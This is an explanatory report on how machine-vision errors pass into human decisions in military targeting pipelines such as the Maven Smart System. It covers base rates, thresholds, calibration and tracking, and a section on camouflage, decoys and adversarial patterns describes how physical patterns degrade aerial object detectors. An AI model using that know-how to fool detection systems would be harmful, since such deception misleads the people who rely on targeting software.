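# How errors pass from machine vision to human decisions in military targeting

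## What a human-supervised targeting pipeline is

Military targeting is the process of choosing what to attack and matching a weapon, or some other response, to it. Much of this work now starts from imagery, and drones and satellites collect far more of it than analysts can watch, so armed forces use software to examine it first. The software finds objects in the images, combines the findings with other intelligence, ranks the results and shows them to people, who decide whether to strike. This chain of sensors, software and people, from raw image to decision, is called a targeting pipeline. It is human-supervised if a person decides whether to use force.

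The US military's Maven Smart System is among the best-documented pipelines of this kind. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published a detailed account of it, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The account draws on official demonstrations, Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, and unpublished documents from Palantir, the main contractor.

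### From drone video to a targeting platform

Maven began as a response to a surplus of drone video. A history of the project by Richard Shultz and General Richard Clarke, written for the Modern War Institute at West Point while Clarke headed US Special Operations Command, cites an estimate that American drones sent back more than 327,000 hours of footage in 2011. In 2016 Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, watched video from small tactical drones in Baghdad and asked who was analysing it, but nobody was.

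In spring 2017 Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up a team to automate the search of drone video for vehicles, people and buildings, so that analysts could spend their time on the footage that mattered. The team's first product reached the Middle East that December and worked on video from the ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, the team paired it with a Navy and Marine Corps tool called Minotaur, which works out an object's coordinates and shows them on a map. This meant that people who had never seen the footage could act on a detection, whereas a box in a video frame is useful mainly to the person watching the video.

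The first users, from a naval special warfare group, were not impressed, and the early algorithms produced many false detections. But the special operations teams who tried the software also asked for ways to click on a dot to create a target record, track an object once the software had found it, and get alerts about activity outside the area on their screens.

Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main industry partner. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps then developed the targeting platform through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, running a new round of development and testing every 90 days. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that at least 21 software and AI companies took part. "Maven" now refers to the wider Pentagon programme, including the vision models, while the Maven Smart System is the platform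 that combines detections with other data.

Use of the Maven Smart System has spread quickly. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) describes a contract meant to reach thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who said there were about 50,000 users by January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, and who linked the rise to the war in Iran. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all of its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

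### The stages

In a hypothetical region, 50 of 10,000 vehicles are missile launchers, and a commander wants to find the launchers.

| Stage | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Light, heat or radar reflections from the region | Images and video with a time and a place |
| Detection and classification | Images and video | Boxes around objects, each with a type ("truck", "launcher") and a confidence score |
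| Tracking and data fusion | Boxes from many moments, plus radar, intercepted signals, reports and databases | Tracks, each a record of what seems to be one object, with a combined estimate of what it is |
| Threat ranking | Tracks and the commander's priorities | An ordered list of possible targets |
| Display | The list, a map, the positions of friendly forces | What the operator sees on the screen |
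| Human review | The screen, and any further evidence the reviewer opens | A target that the reviewer accepts, rejects or sends back |
| Decision | An accepted target, strike options, legal advice | An order to strike, or none |
| Damage assessment | Imagery and reports from after the strike | A judgement of what the weapon hit, and new records |

In practice, the phases of targeting can run at the same time or loop back, as Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*. The time available also varies. US doctrine, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), distinguishes deliberate targeting, which handles planned targets, from dynamic targeting, which handles targets that turn up during current operations, usually within the same 24 hours. A mobile launcher will often fall under dynamic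 targeting, where reviewers have less time.

Maven already combines different kinds of data at the sensor stage. Manson reports that US Central Command's deployment drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The data that can inform a targeting decision includes drone video, ground radar, intercepted signals, documents and synthetic aperture radar, which builds images from radar reflections.

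Vision models then search the live video and satellite feeds, and the user's screen shows a yellow box around each possible target. The model calculates a confidence score for each label, but this score is not necessarily the probability that the label is right. Later software can use the label, location, time and score without going back to the image.

"Ranking" can refer to weapons or targets. CSIS describes a Maven algorithm that proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons available for a given strike. Ranking targets is a separate task, which Probasco lists among the steps that soldiers practise in Scarlet Dragon, after they have found, identified and located possible targets and filtered out the unlawful ones. Blanchard and Bruun say that militaries reportedly already use AI to rank targets.

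A user can view detected objects and confirm or correct the software's labels in one interface. There, the user can also select an object, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike and watch the result on the same feeds. In the version Probasco describes, the software sends the request up the chain of command for approval and can store the damage assessments afterwards.

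Palantir later added large language models, which produce text. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produced vision models for the programme, told Manson that these models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns across time. They can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action. In these uses the language model works from the vision system's detections. Anthropic's Claude was still the model behind these functions when CSIS wrote its account, and the military reportedly used it through Maven in the war in Iran. By then a contract dispute in 2026 had led the Pentagon to tell its vendors to remove Claude from products used in their Pentagon work, and President Trump had given federal agencies six months to stop using it. Palantir says its software can run other companies'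 models.

### Claims about speed and staffing

The claims for Maven are mostly about speed and headcount. CSIS writes that the system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what was possible before. Harper reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it helped strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. An unnamed NGA official told Manson that language models bring a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision.

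Probasco, who interviewed people in the programme and whose team watched one of the development exercises, reports that the 18th Airborne's targeting cell, with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of an Iraq war cell with more than 2,000. Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, each either choosing or dismissing a target. If 20 people shared those decisions evenly and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

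Speed of this kind could plausibly leave more time for judgement. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Maven, said that about 97 percent of analysts' time used to go on gathering data and 3 percent on analysing it. CSIS similarly holds that the system can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but it gives no error rate to support this. The figures above include no count of wrong identifications, most of them come from officials responsible for the programme, and the staffing comparison is between an exercise and a war. Commanders can use the time they save to check each target or to strike more targets, and the goal of 1,000 decisions an hour suggests the second.

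### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Probasco calls Maven a decision-support system, meaning software that informs or recommends while a person decides. US policy distinguishes such systems from autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon defines as weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The definition includes weapons that an operator can override, as long as they can fire without the operator. The Congressional Research Service notes that these definitions rest mainly on the human operator's role, not the technology's sophistication. The same vision model could therefore serve in either kind of system.

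Blanchard and Bruun explain that an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something stops it. When a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only if a person believes the output and acts on it. The person is therefore a safeguard, but only to the extent that they can challenge what the software shows them.

The boundary can also shift with a setting or a rule. The Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires by itself. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but its users have kept the final decision for a human operator, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

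Some lawyers think the term "decision support" is too reassuring. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, draw on the Israeli military's reported use of such systems to argue that the systems take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and may displace people from legally significant decisions. The objection is a serious one even where a person approves every strike. When software narrows 10,000 vehicles to a list of 20, the person choosing from that list makes a real choice, but only among the vehicles the software kept.

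### Three questions inside "identification"

When an officer says that the software has "identified" a target, the officer may mean that it has determined what the object is, whose it is, or whether it may lawfully be attacked. A mistake about any of these is a misidentification.

A vision system mainly helps identify what an object is. It can learn, for example, what a launcher looks like from above. Images are much less useful for determining whom the object belongs to, because both sides may field the same model of vehicle and a civilian's pickup looks like a fighter's. Analysts usually need other evidence for that, such as intercepted signals or the places a vehicle has visited. Whether the object may be attacked depends on its use, who and what is nearby, and the law of war, and the answer can change within minutes.

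In 2019, while US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. This account comes from Manson's book. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, presents it alongside a survivor's testimony. Two of the three men in the vehicle died. The third, who lost an arm, said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. If the survivor is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the error was in the belief about who was inside.

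US doctrine uses different checks for these questions. In target vetting, as set out in the 2018 edition of Joint Publication 3-60, intelligence agencies help confirm what a proposed target is and what it is used for. Vetting is optional. Because vetting every target would overload the agencies, commanders request it for those that they think carry a high risk of mischaracterisation or may have both civilian and military uses. The result does not restrict the commander's authority to strike. A further step, validation, checks the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools.

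Validation starts from an earlier identification of the target. A lawyer whose file describes an enemy missile launcher on open ground may reasonably conclude that an attack would be lawful. If the vehicle is actually a water truck, the legal reasoning is still sound, but it does not apply to the real target.

### Counting the errors

Suppose that the vision system labels 145 of the 10,000 vehicles as launchers, and that 45 of these labels are correct. The other 100 are false alarms, meaning ordinary vehicles labelled as launchers. Blanchard and Bruun call these false positives. The remaining five launchers are misses, because the system has labelled them as something else or has not detected them.

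The base rate is the share of real targets among all the objects examined, here 50 in 10,000, or 0.5 percent. Precision is the share of objects labelled as targets that really are targets, here 45 in 145, or about 31 percent. The system classified 9,895 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise 99 percent accuracy, even though more than two thirds of its launcher labels are wrong. Precision is low because the base rate is low. Even a false-alarm rate of 1 percent produces about 100 errors among 9,950 ordinary vehicles. At a missile base where 50 of 100 vehicles are launchers, the same system would reach a precision of about 99 percent.

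The other two terms describe the person who reviews the labels. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. A reviewer may act on wrong advice, such as by approving one of the 100 false alarms, or may fail to act without an alert, such as by passing over one of the five missed launchers in plain view because it has no box around it. Algorithm aversion, the opposite error, means rejecting a machine's advice when it should have been followed. For example, a reviewer who has just seen several false alarms may dismiss a real launcher despite good supporting evidence.

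How often people agree with the software cannot show which fault they have. A reviewer who rejected all 145 labels would be right 100 times and wrongly dismiss 45 launchers.

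## How the vision system mislabels what it sees

An object detector is a program that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class, such as "truck" or "launcher", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Current detectors are mostly neural networks, which learn what a launcher looks like from examples instead of from rules written by engineers. People draw and label boxes on thousands of images, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its boxes match theirs as closely as possible. Training a single Maven algorithm might take 10,000 labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book. What a network can recognise depends heavily on what its training images contained.

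### From pixels to a box

An image is stored as a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. A satellite image is too large for a network to process at once, so the software usually cuts it into tiles. The network then passes small filters over each tile. Early filters respond to edges and patches of contrast, and later ones respond to combinations of these, such as a long rectangle with a tube along it. For many positions in the tile, the network calculates the corners of a box that might enclose an object there, and a raw score for each class of object on its list. One vehicle usually produces several overlapping boxes, so a clean-up step keeps the box with the highest score and drops the others. If two vehicles stand close together, this step may leave only one box for both.

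Image resolution limits how accurately a vision system can identify an object. A launcher 12 metres long spans about 40 pixels if each pixel represents 30 centimetres of ground, but only four if each represents three metres. Four pixels show too little of its shape for a program or a person to tell it from a lorry.

The network still has to turn its raw scores into confidence scores. A common method is the softmax function:

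confidence in class i = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the raw score for class i, and the sum runs over every class on the list. The confidence scores therefore add up to 1, whatever the object is.

Suppose that the list contains only "truck", "launcher" and "bus", and that the image shows a mobile crane. Its boom lies along a heavy chassis, rather like a missile tube, and the raw scores are 2 for truck, 4 for launcher and 1 for bus. Softmax turns these into 11 percent, 84 percent and 4 percent. If the crane fit every class much worse, and each raw score were three points lower, the confidence scores would be the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores. The 84 percent therefore means that "launcher" fits better than the other classes on the list, even though it may still fit poorly.

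This is why a system with a fixed list of classes tends to assign an unfamiliar object to a familiar class. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the US Naval Institute, Jatho and Kroll (2022) point out that such systems produce an answer even when none of their known patterns applies, and call the result "knowledgeless, baseless guidance". For example, Maven's early models labelled clouds as flying school buses, and in Afghanistan in 2018 they labelled trees as people and rocks as buildings.

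Developers have partial remedies. They can add a "background" class for everything that is not a target, or score each class separately so that an object can score low in every class. They can also train on negative examples, such as cranes that an annotator has marked as "not a launcher". Pierson, a former director for analysis at NGA, writes in *Sensing the Threat* (2026) that negative examples often matter as much as positive ones. But nobody can collect an example of everything that might turn up in a war, and an object missing from the training data may still score highly as a target.

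Pierson notes that an analyst can often manage with "tank" or "truck", but targeting may require telling a T-72 tank from a T-90. Adding these finer classes makes classification harder, because they look more alike from above and developers need more labelled images of each variant.

### Where to set the threshold

A detector produces far more candidate boxes than anyone wants to see, most of them with low scores. Developers or operators therefore set a threshold, and the software passes on only the boxes that score above it. In the hypothetical region with 50 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, three settings of the same detector might give these results:

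| Threshold | Real launchers reported | False launchers reported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35 of 50 | 20 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 45 of 50 | 100 | 31% |
| 0.2 | 49 of 50 | 600 | 8% |

The detector's recall is the share of real targets it reports, which is 90 percent in the middle row. Raising the threshold improves precision and lowers recall, and no setting removes both kinds of error. The right threshold depends on the use. Analysts use Maven's vision models to triage imagery, as Bredenkamp (2026), NGA's director, told the House Armed Services Committee. A low threshold makes sense for triage, since an analyst can dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds, while a target the model misses may go unnoticed. A list of things to strike needs a higher threshold.

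The threshold also hides errors. At 0.9, 15 launchers drop out of the results, and a reviewer who works only from the list cannot tell that the network drew boxes around some of them.

The middle row follows from three numbers: the recall *r*, the false-alarm rate *f* (the share of other vehicles that the detector labels as launchers) and the base rate *b*.

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

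With a recall of 0.9, a false-alarm rate of 0.01 and a base rate of 0.005, the share of labels that are correct is 0.0045 / (0.0045 + 0.00995), or 31 percent. This matches the earlier count of 45 correct labels out of 145.

By the same formula, a commander who needs nine in ten launcher labels to be right could accept only five false alarms among 9,950 vehicles, if recall stayed the same. That is about one in 2,000, or a twentieth of the current rate. Improving recall would hardly help, because a detector that found all 50 launchers but still made 100 false alarms would have a precision of only 33 percent.

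The example also understates the software's errors, because every false label in it falls on a real vehicle. Real detectors also mistake rocks, sheds and shadows for targets, and these errors grow with the area searched. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it had gone into use in Ukraine. If the hypothetical region covered 1,000 square kilometres, that rate would produce 10,000 incorrect detections of all classes. If one in 20 were labelled as launchers, there would be 500 more false launchers, and precision would fall to 7 percent.

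### What a confidence score is worth

If a reviewer sees "launcher, 0.9", it is natural to assume that nine in ten such labels are right. This is true only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches the share of labels that turn out to be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, testers sort the labels into groups with similar confidence scores, compare the average confidence in each group with the share that were correct, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

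ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of labels in group k, and N is the total number. Suppose the launcher detector produced 100 launcher labels on its test images and then the 145 in the region.

| Where | Labels | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images, high scores | 60 | 0.90 | 51 (85%) | 0.05 |
| Test images, lower scores | 40 | 0.60 | 22 (55%) | 0.05 |
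| Region, high scores | 50 | 0.90 | 30 (60%) | 0.30 |
| Region, lower scores | 95 | 0.60 | 15 (16%) | 0.44 |

On the test images the ECE is 0.05, which most developers would accept. In the region it is (50/145 × 0.30) + (95/145 × 0.44), or about 0.39. The software and the way its scores appear on the screen are the same in both places.

A detector can have a low ECE and still not be useful. If the software gave all 145 labels a score of 0.31, the ECE would be practically zero, but the scores would not help separate the 45 launchers from the 100 other vehicles. In this form, ECE also covers only the labels the software reported, so it leaves out the five launchers the detector missed.

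Calibration can fail even if every vehicle in the new region looks like those in the test images, because targets are rarer there. Test sets often contain a much larger share of targets than the real world does, since developers need enough examples to measure performance. Suppose that half the vehicles in a test set were launchers, and that 90 percent of the vehicles scoring 0.9 were launchers. A score of 0.9 was then nine times as common among launchers as among other vehicles. The region has 199 other vehicles for every launcher, so vehicles with that score would include about nine launchers for every 199 others, and the label "launcher" would be right about 4 percent of the time.

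Developers can correct for this if they know the base rate, but a commander searching for hidden launchers usually does not know how many there are. Developers could also measure calibration again in the new region, but someone would have to establish what a sample of the objects really was, which is hard in enemy territory. Pierson writes that there is "limited doctrine for handling confidence scores" in operations, so staff have little official guidance on what to do with a score of 0.9. The way the display presents the number also matters a great deal.

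### New places, seasons and sensors

The clearest public case of calibration failing under new conditions is a US Air Force test of an experimental target recogniser. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports Major General Daniel Simpson's 2021 account of the test. The program had first worked with data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. The testers then gave it data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right about 25 percent of the time, while its stated confidence was about 90 percent.

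If those figures are averages over the same labels, the ECE was at least 0.65. Simpson found the confidence more worrying than the accuracy, saying "It was confidently wrong," and blamed the training data. But he gave only round numbers for one experimental program. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles also changed together, so nobody can tell from his account which change caused the errors.

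A network's confidence can stay high when its accuracy falls because the confidence calculation doesn't check whether an image resembles the training images. During training, the network learns to separate the classes in those images, and it may rely on features that happen to work there, such as the shadow a missile casts when the camera is off to one side. From overhead, the shadow changes or disappears, but the network still calculates a raw score for each class, and softmax still turns the differences between scores into percentages. Developers can add a separate check for unusual inputs, but they then have to set another threshold, and that check will also produce misses and false alarms.

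Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, calls a system "brittle" if it cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. Developers usually address this with more varied training data, which carmakers can get by filming more streets. Armed forces, however, cannot easily photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every angle and in every season. Developers therefore also use synthetic images generated from real ones, but these may leave out whatever was unusual about the real scene.

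Maven ran into the same difficulty in its first deployment, in 2017. After a few days, the software identified people, cars and types of building correctly about 60 percent of the time, according to an account carried by UAS Vision, a drone news site. The team had trained it on thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East, but the new location had more scrub, fewer buildings and some unfamiliar animals. The team updated the algorithm six times in about eight days, and accuracy rose to around 80 percent.

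Later moves to new regions were harder. Models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan fell to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms struggled with snow and with tanks whose turrets had been blown off. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says the US team gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight, using the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, after which the software began to detect objects.

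So a drop in accuracy need not be permanent, but people have to notice it, then collect and label images of the new conditions, and the pipeline may be in use in the meantime. Retraining on one problem may also do little to fix the next. Jatho and Kroll, drawing on experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, report that models trained on a specific kind of image distortion can match or beat people on that distortion without getting better at others. A model trained to handle electrical noise may still fail when there is rain on the lens. People generally handle such changes much better.

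Administrative rules can make mislabeling worse. Pierson writes that the approval process tends to freeze a model in its approved form, and that classification rules often keep developers from the images they need for retraining. An enemy can then make the model out of date by repainting or modifying its vehicles.

### Published accuracy figures

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Nordot's April 2024 version of the same report is narrower. It says soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time and Maven close to 60 percent, falling to 30 percent in snow. Results for tanks may not hold for launchers, cars or buildings, so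 60 percent can't be treated as the system's overall accuracy.

The figures also don't show how likely a given label is to be correct, which is what a commander would most like to know. If "correct 60 percent of the time" means that Maven recognised 60 of every 100 tanks, it measures recall. A detector with that recall would find 30 of the 50 launchers, but its precision would also depend on how often it labelled other things as launchers. If the figure means that 60 percent of Maven's tank labels were right, it measures precision, which would change with the base rate.

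The accuracy figures from Maven's early deployments are also ambiguous. Officials cited 80 percent accuracy after a week, but Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a Lawfare review of Manson's book, that Maven's detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. Both figures could be true, because software can correctly identify 80 percent of real objects even when most of its detections are false. Officials may also have chosen the more favorable figure.

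Comparisons with human analysts also need care, because people and software tend to fail on different images. During preparations for one drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the man in less than a second. During a live raid, an algorithm picked out someone hiding in bushes whom none of the screeners had seen. Analysts who score 84 percent on images they have time to study may do much worse after hours of watching video, and they cannot study every image a satellite collects.

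General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, argued in 2021 that with the right training data an algorithm should correctly name vehicle types more than 90 percent of the time, leaving the soldier to decide whether it was right. Jatho and Kroll reply that such success rates come from narrow tests, and that the test conditions have an outsized effect on the result. They imagine a system that scores 98 percent where a trained person scores 88. A soldier under fire needs to know whether the label is right in this case, which can't be determined from an average. Their objection is convincing when field conditions differ from those in the test, but if the conditions match, a ten-point lead would be a good reason to give the software's label more weight than one's own first impression.

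All these figures are dated. Vision models have improved a great deal since 2024, and Maven's probably have too. But the public evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly about volume and speed. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025), speaking as NGA's director, said that the agency received millions of detections a day and that its models' processing delay had improved by 80 percent in a year. He called distinguishing combatants from non-combatants vital in targeting, but said that the best way to measure the year was "how quickly you're running inference", meaning how fast the models produce their results, which doesn't measure how accurate they are.

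NGA's undated web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* goes further. It says Maven has helped US commands with objectives that include improving models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". The page gives no numbers or test conditions, and it is unclear whether the models have reached that level. Pierson calls the technology mature and argues that the main barriers to its use are institutional. Pierson also writes that newer foundation models, which developers train on very broad data before adapting them, work better with new sensors and in new places. If so, collapses like those of 2021 and 2022 should be less common now. But Pierson says that targeting needs finer labels than ordinary analysis and that static training data quickly goes out of date, so the case for maturity is strongest for general detection and monitoring.

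Whitworth announced NGA's first two accreditations of vision models in May 2025, one of them for a model that Maven uses, and SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) reports a further accreditation campaign that ran until 21 July 2026. The agency has also put accuracy targets into its requests to industry. For a tool that extracts features for maps, it asked for at least 90 percent, with a goal of 99 percent for some items, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. NGA moves to replace manual geospatial analysis with AI*. That target shows little about how well a model finds launchers, because roads and buildings stay in place and nobody hides them. Manson said in March 2026 that the public still needed concrete examples of where the military's algorithms were reliable and where they were not.

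### Camouflage, decoys and adversarial patterns

The errors described so far are accidental, but in war the owner of a launcher has good reason to cause such errors deliberately. Camouflage causes misses by making a real target look like its surroundings, and decoys cause false alarms by making something harmless look like a target. An adversarial pattern exploits the features that a particular network relies on and can cause either kind of error, even though a person sees only meaningless decoration or doesn't notice the pattern at all.

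Ordinary camouflage still works well against software. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front, "because they are all still camouflaged". He thinks the software is effective in large offensives, where targets are out in the open. His figure is an estimate, not a controlled measurement, but he builds such systems and would like to give them more autonomy.

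Decoys lower precision. Suppose the enemy in the hypothetical region puts out 50 dummy launchers, and the detector labels them as launchers as often as it does real ones. It then reports 45 decoys along with the 45 real launchers and 100 other false alarms, and precision falls from 31 to 24 percent. Decoys are also the hardest errors to weed out. A person who looks again at a mislabelled water truck may well see a water truck, but a good decoy looks like a launcher to the person too. Telling a decoy from a real launcher may take other evidence, such as heat, radio signals or a record of movement.

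Research on adversarial patterns began with digital images. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network misclassify a picture, and that the same altered picture often fooled other networks. Later theoretical work by Shafahi and colleagues suggested that some weakness of this kind may be unavoidable. Training a network on altered images makes the known alterations less effective, but Jatho and Kroll, who cite both studies, still count deliberate deception among the unsolved problems.

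Laboratory results carry over to the field only in part. In the digital experiments, researchers typically had full access to the network and could change individual pixels. An army would have to put a physical pattern on or near a vehicle, usually without knowing which model the other side runs, and the pattern would have to work despite distance, haze, changing light and a camera angle the army does not control. Du and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, placed printed patterns on or near real cars and photographed them from above. The detector performed significantly worse, but the researchers had designed the patterns for a detector they chose themselves, and they point to weather, season and distance as obstacles to using such patterns against satellites.

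Retraining may defeat a pattern made for the old version of a model, but it gives less protection against a good decoy or a net that hides the vehicle altogether. For now, evidence from the front suggests these older methods are the more pressing problem.

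## How a wrong label passes through tracking and data fusion

A detector examines each image separately, so it can draw hundreds of boxes around one vehicle in a minute of drone video. Tracking software joins the boxes that seem to show the same object into a track, which records where the object has been, how fast it is moving and what it appears to be. Data fusion then combines the track with other evidence, such as radar, intercepted signals and database records. Both steps usually improve accuracy, because errors that vary at random tend to cancel out. But an error that recurs in every image, or that several sources share, persists, and each new report can raise the software's confidence score for the wrong label.

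### From boxes to a track

A single image can show where an object is but not how fast it is moving. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) explains that a tracker therefore repeatedly predicts where each known object should be in the next image, looks for a new box near that point, and uses the box to correct its estimate. Trackers usually estimate positions with a Kalman filter, which stores each estimate with its uncertainty and gives more weight to either the prediction or the new box, whichever is more certain.

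The matching step can cause a misidentification even if the detector makes no mistake. Suppose a launcher and a water truck drive under a bridge, and the tracker swaps them when they come out. The track labelled "launcher" now follows the water truck. A reviewer who opens an earlier image to check the label will see a real launcher.

Errors in location also carry forward. Karlson, Ban and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Errors in Controlled Turret System Given Target Location Input*, fed a detector's boxes into a simulated gun turret. The turret's controls added little error, so most of the final aiming error came from the detector. The detector's confidence scores were only weakly related to how accurately it placed its boxes. The simulation covered one detector and stationary targets, and it measured errors in a target's location, not its label.

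### How a track's label changes

A tracker can update an object's label with Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting this report if the object is a launcher, divided by the probability of getting it if the object is something else. In the hypothetical region, the odds that a given vehicle is a launcher start at 50 to 9,950, or 1 to 199. The detector has a recall of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, so one launcher label multiplies the odds by 90. The odds become 90 to 199, a probability of 31 percent, which equals the detector's precision.

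The tracker can repeat the calculation for every image, starting each time from the last result. This helps because blur, changing light and partly hidden objects make any single label unreliable (*Hierarchical Bayesian Noise Inference for Robust Real-time Probabilistic Object Classification*, 2016). The system in that paper ran on board a small drone and classified about 13 images a second.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the reports are independent given the object's true type. For example, if the vehicle is really a crane, a mistake in the first image must not make the same mistake more likely in the second.

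### The same mistake in a second image

Suppose the vehicle is the mobile crane whose boom resembles a missile tube. The drone takes a second image a moment later, and the detector labels the crane as a launcher again. A tracker that treats the two labels as independent multiplies the odds by 90 a second time, to 8,100 to 199. Its estimated probability that the vehicle is a launcher rises from 31 to 97.6 percent.

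But the crane has the same boom, in the same light and at nearly the same angle, so once the detector had mislabeled it, it was almost certain to do so again. Of the 145 vehicles labeled as launchers in the first image, 45 are launchers and 100 are not.

| Errors in the second image | Launchers labelled twice | Other vehicles labelled twice | Share that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first | about 40 | 1 | 97.6% |
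| Mostly the same | 44 | 80 | 35% |
| All the same | 45 | 100 | 31% |

In the bottom row, the second image adds no information, so its likelihood ratio should be 1, but the tracker has used 90. At 13 images a second, the tracker would assign the crane a probability above 99.9 percent within a quarter of a second.

Roboticists have long known that similar views of the same scene are not independent evidence. Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*, note that a robot standing still in front of an unchanging scene should learn nothing new after a handful of images. They gave a robot a model of how strongly nearby views are correlated, and it used the model to plan routes that showed it possible signs from more varied positions. In a simulation with two real signs and two false ones, it reached a precision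 of 93 percent. A planner that treated every view as independent became overconfident and reached 54 percent.

That gap probably overstates the benefit, because the two planners differed in other ways and the simulation generated its detections from the researchers' own model. In a simpler test with one sign, the figures were 24 and 20 percent, a difference within the margin of error.

One remedy is to count a new image only if it differs enough from the earlier ones. *Efficient and accurate object detection with simultaneous classification and tracking* (2020) applies this to laser scans, with a user-set threshold. The method also stops classifying an object once confidence in its type is high enough. This saves computing time, but if the label is wrong by then, later views from better angles can't correct it.

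How much a repeated observation is worth depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. For measurements with normally distributed errors, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard formula:

k dependent reports are worth k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. If ρ is 0.9, ten images provide about as much evidence as 1.1 independent images, and a thousand provide hardly more. A long video of a vehicle from one angle may therefore be little better evidence of its type than a single frame.

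### A second sensor that disagrees

A different kind of sensor can correct the mistake. Suppose a radar recognises 80 percent of launchers and wrongly reports 5 percent of other vehicles as launchers, and that its errors are independent of the camera's. The operators point it at all 145 vehicles that the camera labelled as launchers. The radar reports 36 of the 45 real launchers and five of the 100 other vehicles as launchers. Of the 41 vehicles that both sensors label as launchers, 36 (88 percent) are real launchers.

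The radar does not report the crane. The likelihood ratio for a missing report is 0.20 / 0.95, or about 0.21, which lowers the probability that the crane is a launcher from 31 to about 9 percent. The radar also fails to report nine real launchers, so the probability that each is a launcher wrongly falls by the same amount.

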